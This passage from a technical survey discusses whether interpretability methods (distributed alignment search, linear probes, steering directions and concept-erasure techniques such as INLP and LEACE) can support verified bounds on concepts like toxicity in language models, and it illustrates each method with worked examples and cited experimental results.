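3. Adjust the direction slightly to raise that probability, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

DAS minimises the average of −log P(c | base input, h′) over many pairs. The experimenter then measures IIA on new pairs. DAS is trained to produce the outputs that the causal model predicts, whereas a probe is trained to predict concept labels.

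The causal model can be as simple as a single yes-or-no variable. In *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), that variable is whether a sentence contains a "filler", such as a question word that stands for a phrase missing later in the sentence. DAS then learns one direction for the variable. It can also learn a *subspace*, a set of several perpendicular directions whose components the experimenter swaps together.

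*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to a large language model. It compared four hypotheses about how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two limits. The best IIA for each hypothesis was 0.90 for a causal model with a variable for whether the price exceeds the lower limit, 0.86 for one with a variable for each limit, 0.70 for one based on the midpoint between the limits, and 0.72 for one based on the interval as a whole. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. For the two-limit causal model, replacing the learned alignment at one location with a random one lowered the IIA from 0.83 to 0.53. The learned alignments also continued to work when Wu and colleagues added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

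Each variable in Alpaca took up 5–10% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 directions. A bound on one score limits only one of these directions, so a high IIA for the whole subspace doesn't show that the variable itself is bounded. Showing that requires measuring IIA with swaps along only the direction that the verifier bounds.

### What an exact abstraction would license

Suppose the abstraction holds exactly for every input in R and every swap, and a single direction holds the variable V. Suppose also that V never falls as the score rises. The argument is then:

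1. Score(x) ≤ c for every x in R (proved).
2. V(x) = τ(score(x)), where τ never decreases (exact abstraction with a rising variable).
3. V(x) is at most τ(c) for every x in R (conclusion).

If no input has a score of exactly c, τ(c) is the highest value of V at any score up to c. In the tiny network, a bound of 0.5 leaves 0 as the only possible score, so V1 must be false.

The second step is a linking premise that allows no exceptions. If two inputs had the same score but different values of V, τ could not assign a single value to that score, and the abstraction would fail. V must also rise with the score. If V were true at both very low and very high scores, an upper bound on the score would not rule it out.

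With an exact abstraction, we could also work out which bounds carry over to behaviour by reasoning about the causal model instead of the network. An upper bound that makes V1 false rules out the output "true" if the causal model is V1 AND V2, but not if it is V1 OR V2. The same difference holds between the minimum and maximum in the toy networks.

Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high IIA on the tested pairs does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. These claims are compatible because Wu and colleagues define IIA over all possible inputs, whereas any experiment on a language model measures it on a sample.

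### An average over the pairs that experimenters chose

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats IIA as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, so its sampling error can be bounded. With n independent swaps, the measured IIA is within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the true average with at least 95% confidence, which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 swaps.

The choice of distribution can matter much more. Asiaee compressed a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether the compressed and original networks responded alike to swaps. They did so 99% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Estimating either figure more precisely would not settle which distribution is relevant to a certificate.

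The failures may be concentrated in R, as a probe's errors may be. If R contains 1% of inputs, IIA can be 99% even if every swap whose base is in R fails.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, uses the position of a statement in a list to answer a question about it. Their prompts listed ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked a question such as who filled a cup. They counted two prompts as interchangeable if swaps between them worked in both directions, which was true of only 24% of pairs. The prompts that worked well together mostly asked about the first three statements or the last one, while the failures were mostly in the middle of the list. Successful swaps at either end would therefore give little support to an upper bound proved for questions about the fifth statement.

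A stricter alternative is to measure the largest disagreement over all interventions instead of the average. In their theory paper, Geiger and colleagues attribute this measure to Beckers and colleagues. A verified bound requires the largest disagreement, but testing a sample of swaps can't rule out a larger disagreement on an untested swap.

### Where the variable gets its name

The experimenter also chooses what to call the variable, and that label can be wrong even when IIA is perfect. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for a variable representing whether one word entails the other. But a second search inside that subspace split it almost perfectly into two parts that held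 the identities of the two words. The model had stored the words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. In another network, trained to compare pairs of objects, the same test could not split the variable for whether two objects match, which suggests that this network did represent the relation itself.

The choice of inputs can also make two variables indistinguishable. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to compute (A AND B) OR C, where A, B and C are each true half the time. DAS found an early location with an IIA of about 78% for the final answer, but further analysis showed that this location tracked only C. Unless A and B are both true, the answer equals C, so swapping C has the same effect as swapping the answer. If A, B and C are independent, swapping C alone should match the predictions for the final answer on 13 of every 16 pairs, or 81%, close to the measured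 78%. If A and B had never both been true in the data, the IIA would have been 100%, and an experimenter could reasonably have concluded that the location represented the final answer.

Likewise, if rude wording and hostile meaning always occur together in the test prompts, a direction will have the same IIA whichever of the two the causal model uses. Distinguishing the two requires swaps that involve sarcastic or quoted insults.

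## Choosing the direction to certify

A verifier bounds the score along one direction, so someone has to choose that direction before the proof begins. Common methods can give very different directions for the same concept, even on the same activations. *Least squares* finds the weights that minimise the squared error of a linear prediction, and *ridge regression* adds a penalty for large weights. The other two methods are the difference of averages and DAS, which learns from swaps instead of labels. Some of these directions are good for reading a concept and others for changing it, which is one reason a probe and an intervention can disagree.

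### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose an activation has two entries, h1 = s + d and h2 = d. Here s is 1 for a toxic comment and −1 for a harmless one, and d measures how much longer the comment is than average. Half the comments are toxic, d has a variance of 4, and s and d are unrelated.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up a signal of interest mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, which gives the two sensors equally large weights even though the second contains none of that signal.

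| Method | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, −1) | s |
| Ridge regression with a moderate penalty | (2, −1) | 2s + d |
| Difference of averages | (1, 0) | s + d |

A short toxic comment with d = −3 has the activation (−2, −3), and a harmless comment of average length has (−1, 0). Along the difference of averages, the toxic comment scores −2 and the harmless one −1, so proving that this score stays below −1.5 would not rule out toxicity. The least-squares score is 1 for every toxic comment and −1 for every harmless one, so proving that it stays below 0 would rule out toxicity.

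Changing a comment from harmless to toxic without changing its length adds (2, 0) to the activation. This is the direction of the difference of averages. Haufe and colleagues call such a direction an *activation pattern*, because it shows where the signal appears in the data. They call the probe's weights an *extraction filter*, because the weights also have to cancel out everything else. For a single score with weights w, the pattern is

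a = Σw / (variance of the score),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so Σw = (1, 0). For least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each entry and the label, and for a yes-or-no concept this is proportional to the difference of averages. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the entries are uncorrelated and equally variable, but activations rarely meet that condition.

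The interchange formula from the previous section uses one direction v both to read the source's score and to write it into the base. Swapping along (1, −1) gives the base the source's value of s, but also changes h2, which holds the length. Swapping along (1, 0) leaves h2 alone, but copies the source's length into h1 along with its toxicity. To change only toxicity, an experimenter can read with the filter and write with the pattern:

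h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)a, where w·a = 1.

If the output depends only on the score w·h, a swap along w will change it as expected. A failed swap along w therefore shows that the network does not compute its output from this score alone, though it may still use the concept through another direction. A successful swap along the pattern can show that the network uses the concept, but not that it uses the particular score in the certificate.

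### Why least squares inflates quiet directions

In the example, least squares was the best choice for reading. With thousands of entries it can instead choose a direction that has almost no effect on the network, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain. They describe activations using *principal directions*, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the activation's components along them are uncorrelated. The squared error then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If z_j is the component of activation j and f_j is the value to predict, both measured from their averages, the weight W on that direction minimises

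Σ(W z_j − f_j)² + λW²,

where λ is the ridge penalty. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples, n, gives

W = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

Least squares is the case λ = 0. Along a "quiet" direction, where activations hardly vary, it divides the covariance with the target by a very small variance. Even if the direction is unrelated to the target, sampling noise typically produces a covariance of about σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations' component along the direction and of the target. The least-squares weight is then about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks.

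Here is an example with 10,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1.

| Principal direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, related to the target | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.399 |
| Quiet, unrelated to the target | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

The least-squares direction is almost 88° away from the high-variance principal direction, but its predictions still depend mostly on activation along that principal direction. A typical activation contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 through the high-variance direction and only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 through the low-variance one, where the first number in each product is the probe's weight and the second is the size of the activation. A probe can therefore predict well even when its weights point almost entirely along a direction unrelated to the target. The small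 ridge penalty brings the probe's direction to within 0.2° of the high-variance one.

As λ increases, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so the ridge direction turns from the least-squares filter towards its pattern. This is not always an improvement. In the toxicity example, the useful signal lay mostly along the lower-variance principal direction because variation in length increased the variance along the other one, and ridge regression made the score depend on length again. Emneby and colleagues say that they identify a failure of least squares but do not prove that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses.

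### A toy transformer and Llama's birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first is a small transformer trained on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. This one has three states and three symbols. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each state given the symbols so far, called its belief. Both the belief and the correct next-symbol prediction can be calculated exactly, so the experimenters knew what the network should output if its belief changed. They fitted probes for the belief on every sequence of up to eight symbols, then shifted activations along the probes' directions to move the belief towards a chosen target.

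The second network is Llama-2-7B, which completed 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probes predicted the birth year from the activation at layer 8. To test a direction, the experimenters swapped the activation components along it between prompts about two people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that of the person whose component was swapped in.

In the table, probe loss is the squared error in predicting the belief or birth year, and intervention loss is the squared difference between the network's output after the change and the correct output. Each ridge probe uses the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss out of about a dozen.

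| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov model | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov model | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
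| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(The belief takes up two dimensions, so for the hidden Markov model the angles are the larger of the two angles between planes. The probe loss for DAS comes from a regression fitted to the components it found.)

In both networks, least squares gave the lowest probe loss and the highest intervention loss. Moving the toy transformer's activations along the least-squares directions barely changed its output. For Llama, the intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

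Testing the probes on new examples exposed the problem only in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues trained on 80% of the prompts, the least-squares loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Noise would produce a least-squares gap of about this size. For well-behaved random data, fitting 4,096 weights to 6,400 examples should make the loss on new examples (6,400/2,304)² ≈ 7.7 times the training loss, and the measured ratio is 7.6. On held-out sequences from the hidden Markov model, though, the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe, and its directions still had almost no effect on the output, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong probe for intervention. The main experiment on this network used every possible sequence, so sampling noise can't explain the covariances there.

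Directions that have no effect individually might still have one together. To check this, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights in Llama and found no combination that affected the predicted decade. Those 100 directions account for only about 35% of the total squared weight, so the check doesn't cover the whole probe.

Even the better directions gave far from complete control over the decade Llama predicts. The square root of the intervention loss gives a typical error of 3.7 decades for least squares, 2.7 for ridge regression and 2.5 for DAS. The DAS direction is also a poor way to read birth years. Its probe loss is 0.689 on a target with a variance of 1, so its score accounts for only 31% of the variation, compared with 75% for the ridge direction. The ridge direction is therefore better than DAS for certifying a fact about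 the person in the prompt. DAS's lower intervention error is a reason to prefer it for certifying the decade Llama predicts, but neither direction controls that prediction well enough for a bound on the score to determine it.

The closeness of the ridge and DAS directions is still informative, because each ridge probe was fitted to labels alone and intervention results were used only to choose between the probes. Ridge regression also did not simply pick out the highest-variance direction, since Llama's first principal direction has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the chosen ridge direction. The experiments cover only one large language model and regression probes, whereas most probes for safety-relevant concepts are classifiers.

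### Certifying a quiet direction

Suppose a verifier proved an upper bound on a least-squares score in the toy transformer. On the sequences used to fit the probe, the score follows the belief with a typical error of about 0.01, and the output follows the belief too. The bound would therefore give information about both the belief and the output on those sequences.

A bound over a box of activations would barely constrain the output. The interventions show that the score can change while the output stays nearly the same. The belief that the network uses can also change while the score stays low, so the box may contain points with low scores but very different outputs.

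The bound might also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the verifier overestimates the highest possible score by 0.01 along a direction of length 1. The ridge score has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the error hardly matters. The least-squares score has a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so the same error is more than 90 standard deviations, and the bound would allow any belief.

Rounding could also be a problem. One principal direction with a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁹ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. If activations are stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, neighbouring values near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, which is about 100 times that standard deviation, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic might not hold for the network as it runs.

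### Truth features that the model hardly uses

A direction that affects the output can still have large components that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while prompts told the model to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. They split the activations into features using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If feature i has strength f_i and direction d_i, the probe's score is approximately

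w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

They ranked the features by how closely d_i aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to f_i. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some difference is expected because the shared features were partly selected for their influence on the output, but the 16 features with the highest sensitivity flipped only about 5% of answers, so sensitivity alone doesn't explain the result. The gap was smaller when the researchers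 chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, where shared features flipped 12% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

Ranking features by alignment ignores how active they are. A similar problem arises with quiet directions, where a large weight multiplies a component that hardly varies. Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which accounts for activity, and found that removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. The probe therefore contained useful information about what the model uses, but its largest weights were a poor guide to it.

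Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model uses the direction, but most of its answers don't depend on it. Even an upper bound that forced the truth score to zero would not stop the model from answering "True". A bound on the score also limits only the sum of the features' contributions. If the features the model uses contribute 3 and the others contribute −2, the score is 1, which is within a limit of 2 even though the part that affects the answer exceeds that limit.

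The experiment also gives some evidence about classifiers, which Emneby and colleagues' theory doesn't cover. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic classifiers for truth with several penalties. All were at least 98% accurate on the training data, but the 30 features with the largest weights were almost completely different in the classifier with no penalty and the one with the strongest penalty. So accuracy didn't determine which direction a verifier would receive.

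Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found an even sharper separation for toxicity in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that supported only the probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 without changing the next word in any test. Removing features that supported only the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score at 102. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing probe-only features changed the next word in 25% of cases. However, the next word is a narrow test of whether the model uses a variable. After a toxic quotation in a harassment report, a model might write "The platform removed" whether or not its variable for toxicity would affect a later refusal.

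### When near-perfect probes and interventions disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared probes with interventions in models trained on both text and images. They subtracted the average activation for images from the average for text, then removed the component along the resulting direction while the models solved problems written only in words. Some problems were spatial, such as deciding whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, and others were controls that required only logic.

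The probes in the table distinguish spatial problems from controls.

| Model | Probe using all entries | Probe using only the removed direction | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | 100% | 100% | Spatial accuracy fell 27.6 points; control accuracy rose 5.6 |
| BAGEL, image-understanding direction | At least 99.9% | 73% | No significant extra damage to spatial problems |
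| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | 100% | 54% | Spatial accuracy fell 75.7 points; control accuracy rose 2.0 |

The two tests agree in Chameleon. In BAGEL, a probe was nearly perfect but the intervention had no effect. That probe used every entry of the activation, while the intervention removed only one direction, so the 73% probe is a fairer comparison. Qwen had the opposite mismatch, in which removing the direction did great damage even though a probe along it was less accurate than probes along random directions, which averaged 82.5%.

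These probes could also have succeeded by detecting vocabulary, since the spatial problems contain words like "left" and "forward" while the logic problems contain "True" and "and". Zhang and colleagues therefore trained other probes on the movement problems alone, to predict whether the path ended ahead of or behind the start. These reached 82.5% accuracy on BAGEL's activations, compared with 67% for always giving the most common answer. The activations therefore contained spatial information, but removing the image-understanding direction did not selectively disrupt its use.

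The data used to compute the direction made a large difference. BAGEL processes images differently for understanding and for generation. When Zhang and colleagues computed the direction from image-generation data instead, removing it lowered scores on the spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on the controls. A null result for one direction therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept.

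### Steering one concept and moving others

An intervention that changes the output may have changed more than the intended concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025, published at ACL 2026), Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By correlational measures, most features responded to only one concept.

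Mueller and colleagues then *steered* the model by setting the feature most correlated with a concept to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Steering usually strengthened the intended concept, but also moved several others. They divided the size of the intended effect by the sum of the unintended ones. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders and models, so the side effects added up to more than the intended effect in every case. At a ratio of 0.25, they add up to four times as much. Steering towards positive sentiment can affect eight other concept values, so at that ratio the average side effect would be half the size of the intended one.

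Steering two features together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Showing that two features don't interact therefore doesn't show that each controls only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues measured the effects with probes rather than in generated text, so some of the side effects might never reach the output. They also steered strongly and used sentences simpler than ordinary text.

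Steering along the toxicity direction may also change another concept that the model associates with refusal. This weakens a certificate's inference from "steering along the toxicity direction causes refusals" to "toxicity causes refusals".

### What theory says about writing directions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give conditions under which a writing direction has no side effects. Their theory concerns the last activation, h, from which a language model computes the probability of each next word. The model has a vector u for every word, and the probability is proportional to exp(h·u). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

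h·(u(queen) − u(king)).

If the differences for all such pairs, like "woman" and "man", are parallel to one direction r, then h·r gives the log-odds for every pair up to a positive factor. This makes r a reading direction for gender. Unlike a probe's direction, r does not pick up correlated concepts. For example, if French training texts were mostly about men, a probe for gender might learn to detect French.

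Changing gender without changing the language requires adding a direction q with q·r_gender > 0 and q·r_French = 0. Suppose r_gender = (1, 0) and r_French = (1, 1). Adding r_gender to the activation raises the log-odds of female words by 1 and those of French words by 1. Adding q = (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on French. The direction for reading gender, r_gender, is therefore 45° from the direction for writing it, q.

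Park and colleagues show how to convert one into the other by redefining perpendicularity so that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. They estimate the conversion from the covariance matrix of the word vectors, assuming that a random word's value for one concept is independent of its value for the other. The theory also assumes that concepts have two values and that the output word reveals which one applies, and it doesn't cover a toxicity direction in a middle layer. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions they observed occur practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them, so observing them is weak evidence for the theory.

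The choice of what counts as perpendicular also affects the interventions. Stretching the activations and adjusting the word vectors to compensate changes the angles between directions but leaves every probability and every score h·r the same. An ordinary interchange depends on the choice because it leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. The ridge penalty and the angles in Emneby and colleagues' table also depend on it, but a bound on a score does not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

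In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Belrose gives a reason for editing along the difference of averages, δ, when nobody knows which direction the network reads. Belrose assumes that later layers detect a yes-or-no concept with an unknown linear predictor p·h + b, and shows that editing along δ is *worst-case optimal*, meaning it is the best choice against the least favourable predictor.

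This follows from assuming that the predictor does better than a constant guess under a convex loss that rewards higher scores for toxic comments and lower scores for harmless ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each group's scores with their average can't increase the expected loss. If the toxic average were no higher than the harmless one, giving every comment the same score between the two averages would do at least as well, which contradicts the assumption. The toxic average must therefore exceed the harmless one. The difference is p·δ, so p·δ > 0, and adding δ raises the score of every useful linear predictor. Moving in any other direction would lower the score of some useful predictor.

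This guarantee covers only yes-or-no concepts that the network reads linearly. It ensures that the score moves the right way, but not that it moves far enough to change the output or that other concepts stay the same. In the earlier two-entry network, both entries are 1 for toxic comments and 0 for harmless ones, but only the second causes refusal. Adding δ = (1, 1) to a harmless comment's activation causes a refusal, and would also do so if the network used the first entry instead. But a proof that h1 + h2 ≤ 1, the midpoint between the two groups, doesn't rule out refusal, because the network refuses at (0, 1), which satisfies that bound.

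## Removing the concept to test whether the direction is all of it

An upper bound on a score constrains the activation along only one direction. In the two-entry network where toxic comments set both entries to 1, proving that the first entry stays low does not rule out refusals, because the network uses the second. Researchers look for such additional copies of the concept by deleting the direction from the activation and examining what remains. The general technique, *concept erasure*, changes activations so that a stated class of classifiers can no longer predict the concept from them.

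After deleting the direction, an experimenter can check whether a new probe can still detect the concept and whether the model still behaves as before. The second check matters more for a bound on behaviour, which requires that the behaviour never occur without a high score. For a bound on a property of the input, such as toxicity, a second copy of the concept elsewhere in the network does no harm as long as every toxic comment also has a high score. But the network may register toxicity in some comments only through that copy.

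### Deleting one direction

If w has length 1, the edit

h′ = h − (w·h)w

sets every score to 0 and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. The table applies it to the four comments from the first toxicity example, once with w = (1, 0) and once with the difference of averages, w = (0.6, 0.8). Each edit leaves one number per comment, the component along the perpendicular direction.

| Comment | Activation | Left after deleting (1, 0) | Left after deleting (0.6, 0.8) |
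|---|---|---|---|
| First insult | (5, 3) | 3 | 2.2 |
| Second insult | (3, 5) | 5 | −0.6 |
| Weather report | (2, 1) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Recipe | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.6 |

A probe that uses only the first entry classifies all four comments correctly with a cutoff of 2.5. If we delete that entry, the second separates the comments just as well with a cutoff of 2. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that, in general, several directions can each capture part of a concept.

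The remedy in that paper is *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction the classifier found, and repeats this on what is left until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round also deletes the second entry. All four activations are then (0, 0), so they contain no information about toxicity or anything else.

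Deleting the difference of averages took one step. It left the insults at 2.2 and −0.6 and the harmless comments at 1.0 and 0.6, so both groups average 0.8. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this kind of single deletion with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single deletion was about as effective at keeping linear classifiers from detecting gender, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

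### The LEACE theorem

Equal averages matter because of a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). It states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor w·h + b achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean activation.

Suppose the means are equal. As in Belrose's argument about editing, replacing each activation with its class mean can't raise a convex loss. All activations are then the same point, so the predictor gives a constant answer. Now suppose the means differ, and start from the best constant prediction, which is the share p of toxic comments. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to w at this point is

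−p(1 − p)(μ_toxic − μ_harmless).

This is not zero, so adding a small weight along the difference of means lowers the loss.

The theorem does not cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. In the last column of the table, a cutoff of 1.5 classifies three of the four comments correctly, while a constant answer gets two right. A classifier trained with cross-entropy would still learn a weight of zero, because any weight that lowers the loss on one insult raises it more on the other.

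The theorem also tells us when deleting a single direction can work. For a yes-or-no concept, projecting out w equalises the averages only if w is parallel to their difference. Other edits can equalise them too, and the LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes activations least on average, measured by squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

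h′ = h − (w·(h − μ))δ,

where μ is the overall mean, δ is the difference between the class means, and w is the least-squares filter scaled so that w·δ = 1. LEACE therefore reads with the filter and writes along the pattern, as in the interventions that changed toxicity without changing length. In that example, h1 = s + d and h2 = d, where s is 1 for toxic comments and −1 for harmless ones, and d is the length relative to the average.

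| Edit | Activation afterwards | Toxic and harmless averages | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the filter (1, −1) | (d + s/2, d + s/2) | (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| Project out the difference of averages (1, 0) | (0, d) | equal | 5 |
| LEACE | (d, d) | equal | 1 |

In the first row, a bound that keeps the score along the filter below 0 rules out toxic comments, even though toxicity is still partly readable after deleting the filter's direction. So for a property of the input, a failed erasure test does not by itself refute the certificate.

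### When only a nonlinear classifier succeeds

Deleting the direction (0.6, 0.8) gave the two insults and the two harmless comments the same average, 0.8, but the activations still contain information about toxicity. Both insults lie 1.4 away from that average, and both harmless comments lie 0.2 away. The rule "toxic if more than 1 away from 0.8" classifies all four correctly, but no linear classifier can use it.

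Real activations also retain concepts in this way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' activations on photographs of celebrities' faces. A linear probe fitted and tested on the data used for the erasure had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, because the averages were no longer exactly equal. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use a concept when a linear probe for it performs at chance.

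Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers is harder than hiding it from linear ones, and usually removes more of the other information in the activations. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on BERT's activations, erasing gender from those for short biographies and race from those for tweets. Even after the best of these methods, nonlinear classifiers scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the activation and the concept are independent. It brought the classifiers close to chance, but the activations also lost information about the writers' professions. The loss was mild for the language model DeepSeek when the encoders were given profession labels. Akbari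 and colleagues infer that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession, not necessarily how the two are linked in the world.

A newer method, from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trains an encoder that turns the activation into a code z, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from z and the concept's value. If z is independent of the concept, no classifier of any kind can predict the concept from z better than chance. If the rebuilding is also perfect, z must keep all the other information in the activation, because the decoder's only other input is the concept's value. On the biographies, with gender accuracy down to about chance (56%), classifiers using z predicted professions with 74% accuracy, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them.

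The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the activation's content. Toxicity probably isn't, since it tends to occur with certain topics and rude wording. Simai and colleagues also point out that training on a finite sample may not reach the ideal conditions. In their simulations, though, small departures from independence did little harm.

The method is awkward for testing behaviour because the code z is not an activation, so the network can't continue from it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead use a projection, which leaves an activation the later layers can process. They choose the projection to make the classes' whole distributions match, not just their averages. In the four-comment example, the only projection that achieves this deletes both dimensions.

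### Concepts that remain readable within a group

A concept that can't be read from activations across all inputs can still be readable within a group of them. He et al. give a minimal example. Let A and B be independent coin flips, and let the activation left after erasure record only whether they match. The activation alone gives no information about B, but anyone who also knows A can work out B.

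They found a practical case in hospital chest X-rays, where they erased the presence of a chest tube while trying to keep a collapsed lung detectable. About 88% of the pictures with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without, and LEACE has to make these averages equal. If it shifts all the tube pictures by the same amount, their scores drop by 0.77 relative to the others. A picture with a tube then scores lower than one without a tube that has the same diagnosis.

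He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When two yes-or-no labels are associated, any edit that equalises the averages both overall and within each diagnosis must also remove any difference between the average activations for the two diagnoses. In the X-ray data, classifiers given the diagnosis could still detect a tube within diagnosis groups after LEACE, with an AUC of 0.77, down from 0.87. A version of LEACE that equalises averages within each group did not lower that figure much, but it reduced the AUC for linear detection of collapsed lungs by only 0.04, compared with 0.18 for standard LEACE.

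An erasure test on all inputs can miss information about the concept that remains in a certificate's region R. If toxicity usually comes with rude wording, the test may detect no remaining information about toxicity across all comments, even though a probe can still pick out sarcastic insults among the politely worded comments in R. The test therefore needs inputs like those in R.

### Whether the behaviour persists

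The first large test of how erasing a concept affects a model's behaviour showed that a concept can be readable from the activations yet have no measurable effect on behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's activations just before the model predicts each word. As a control, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. BERT identified about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

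| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

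Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much removing it affected the model's predictions. Probes could read phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did not hurt the predictions at all, while removing part-of-speech information hurt them badly.

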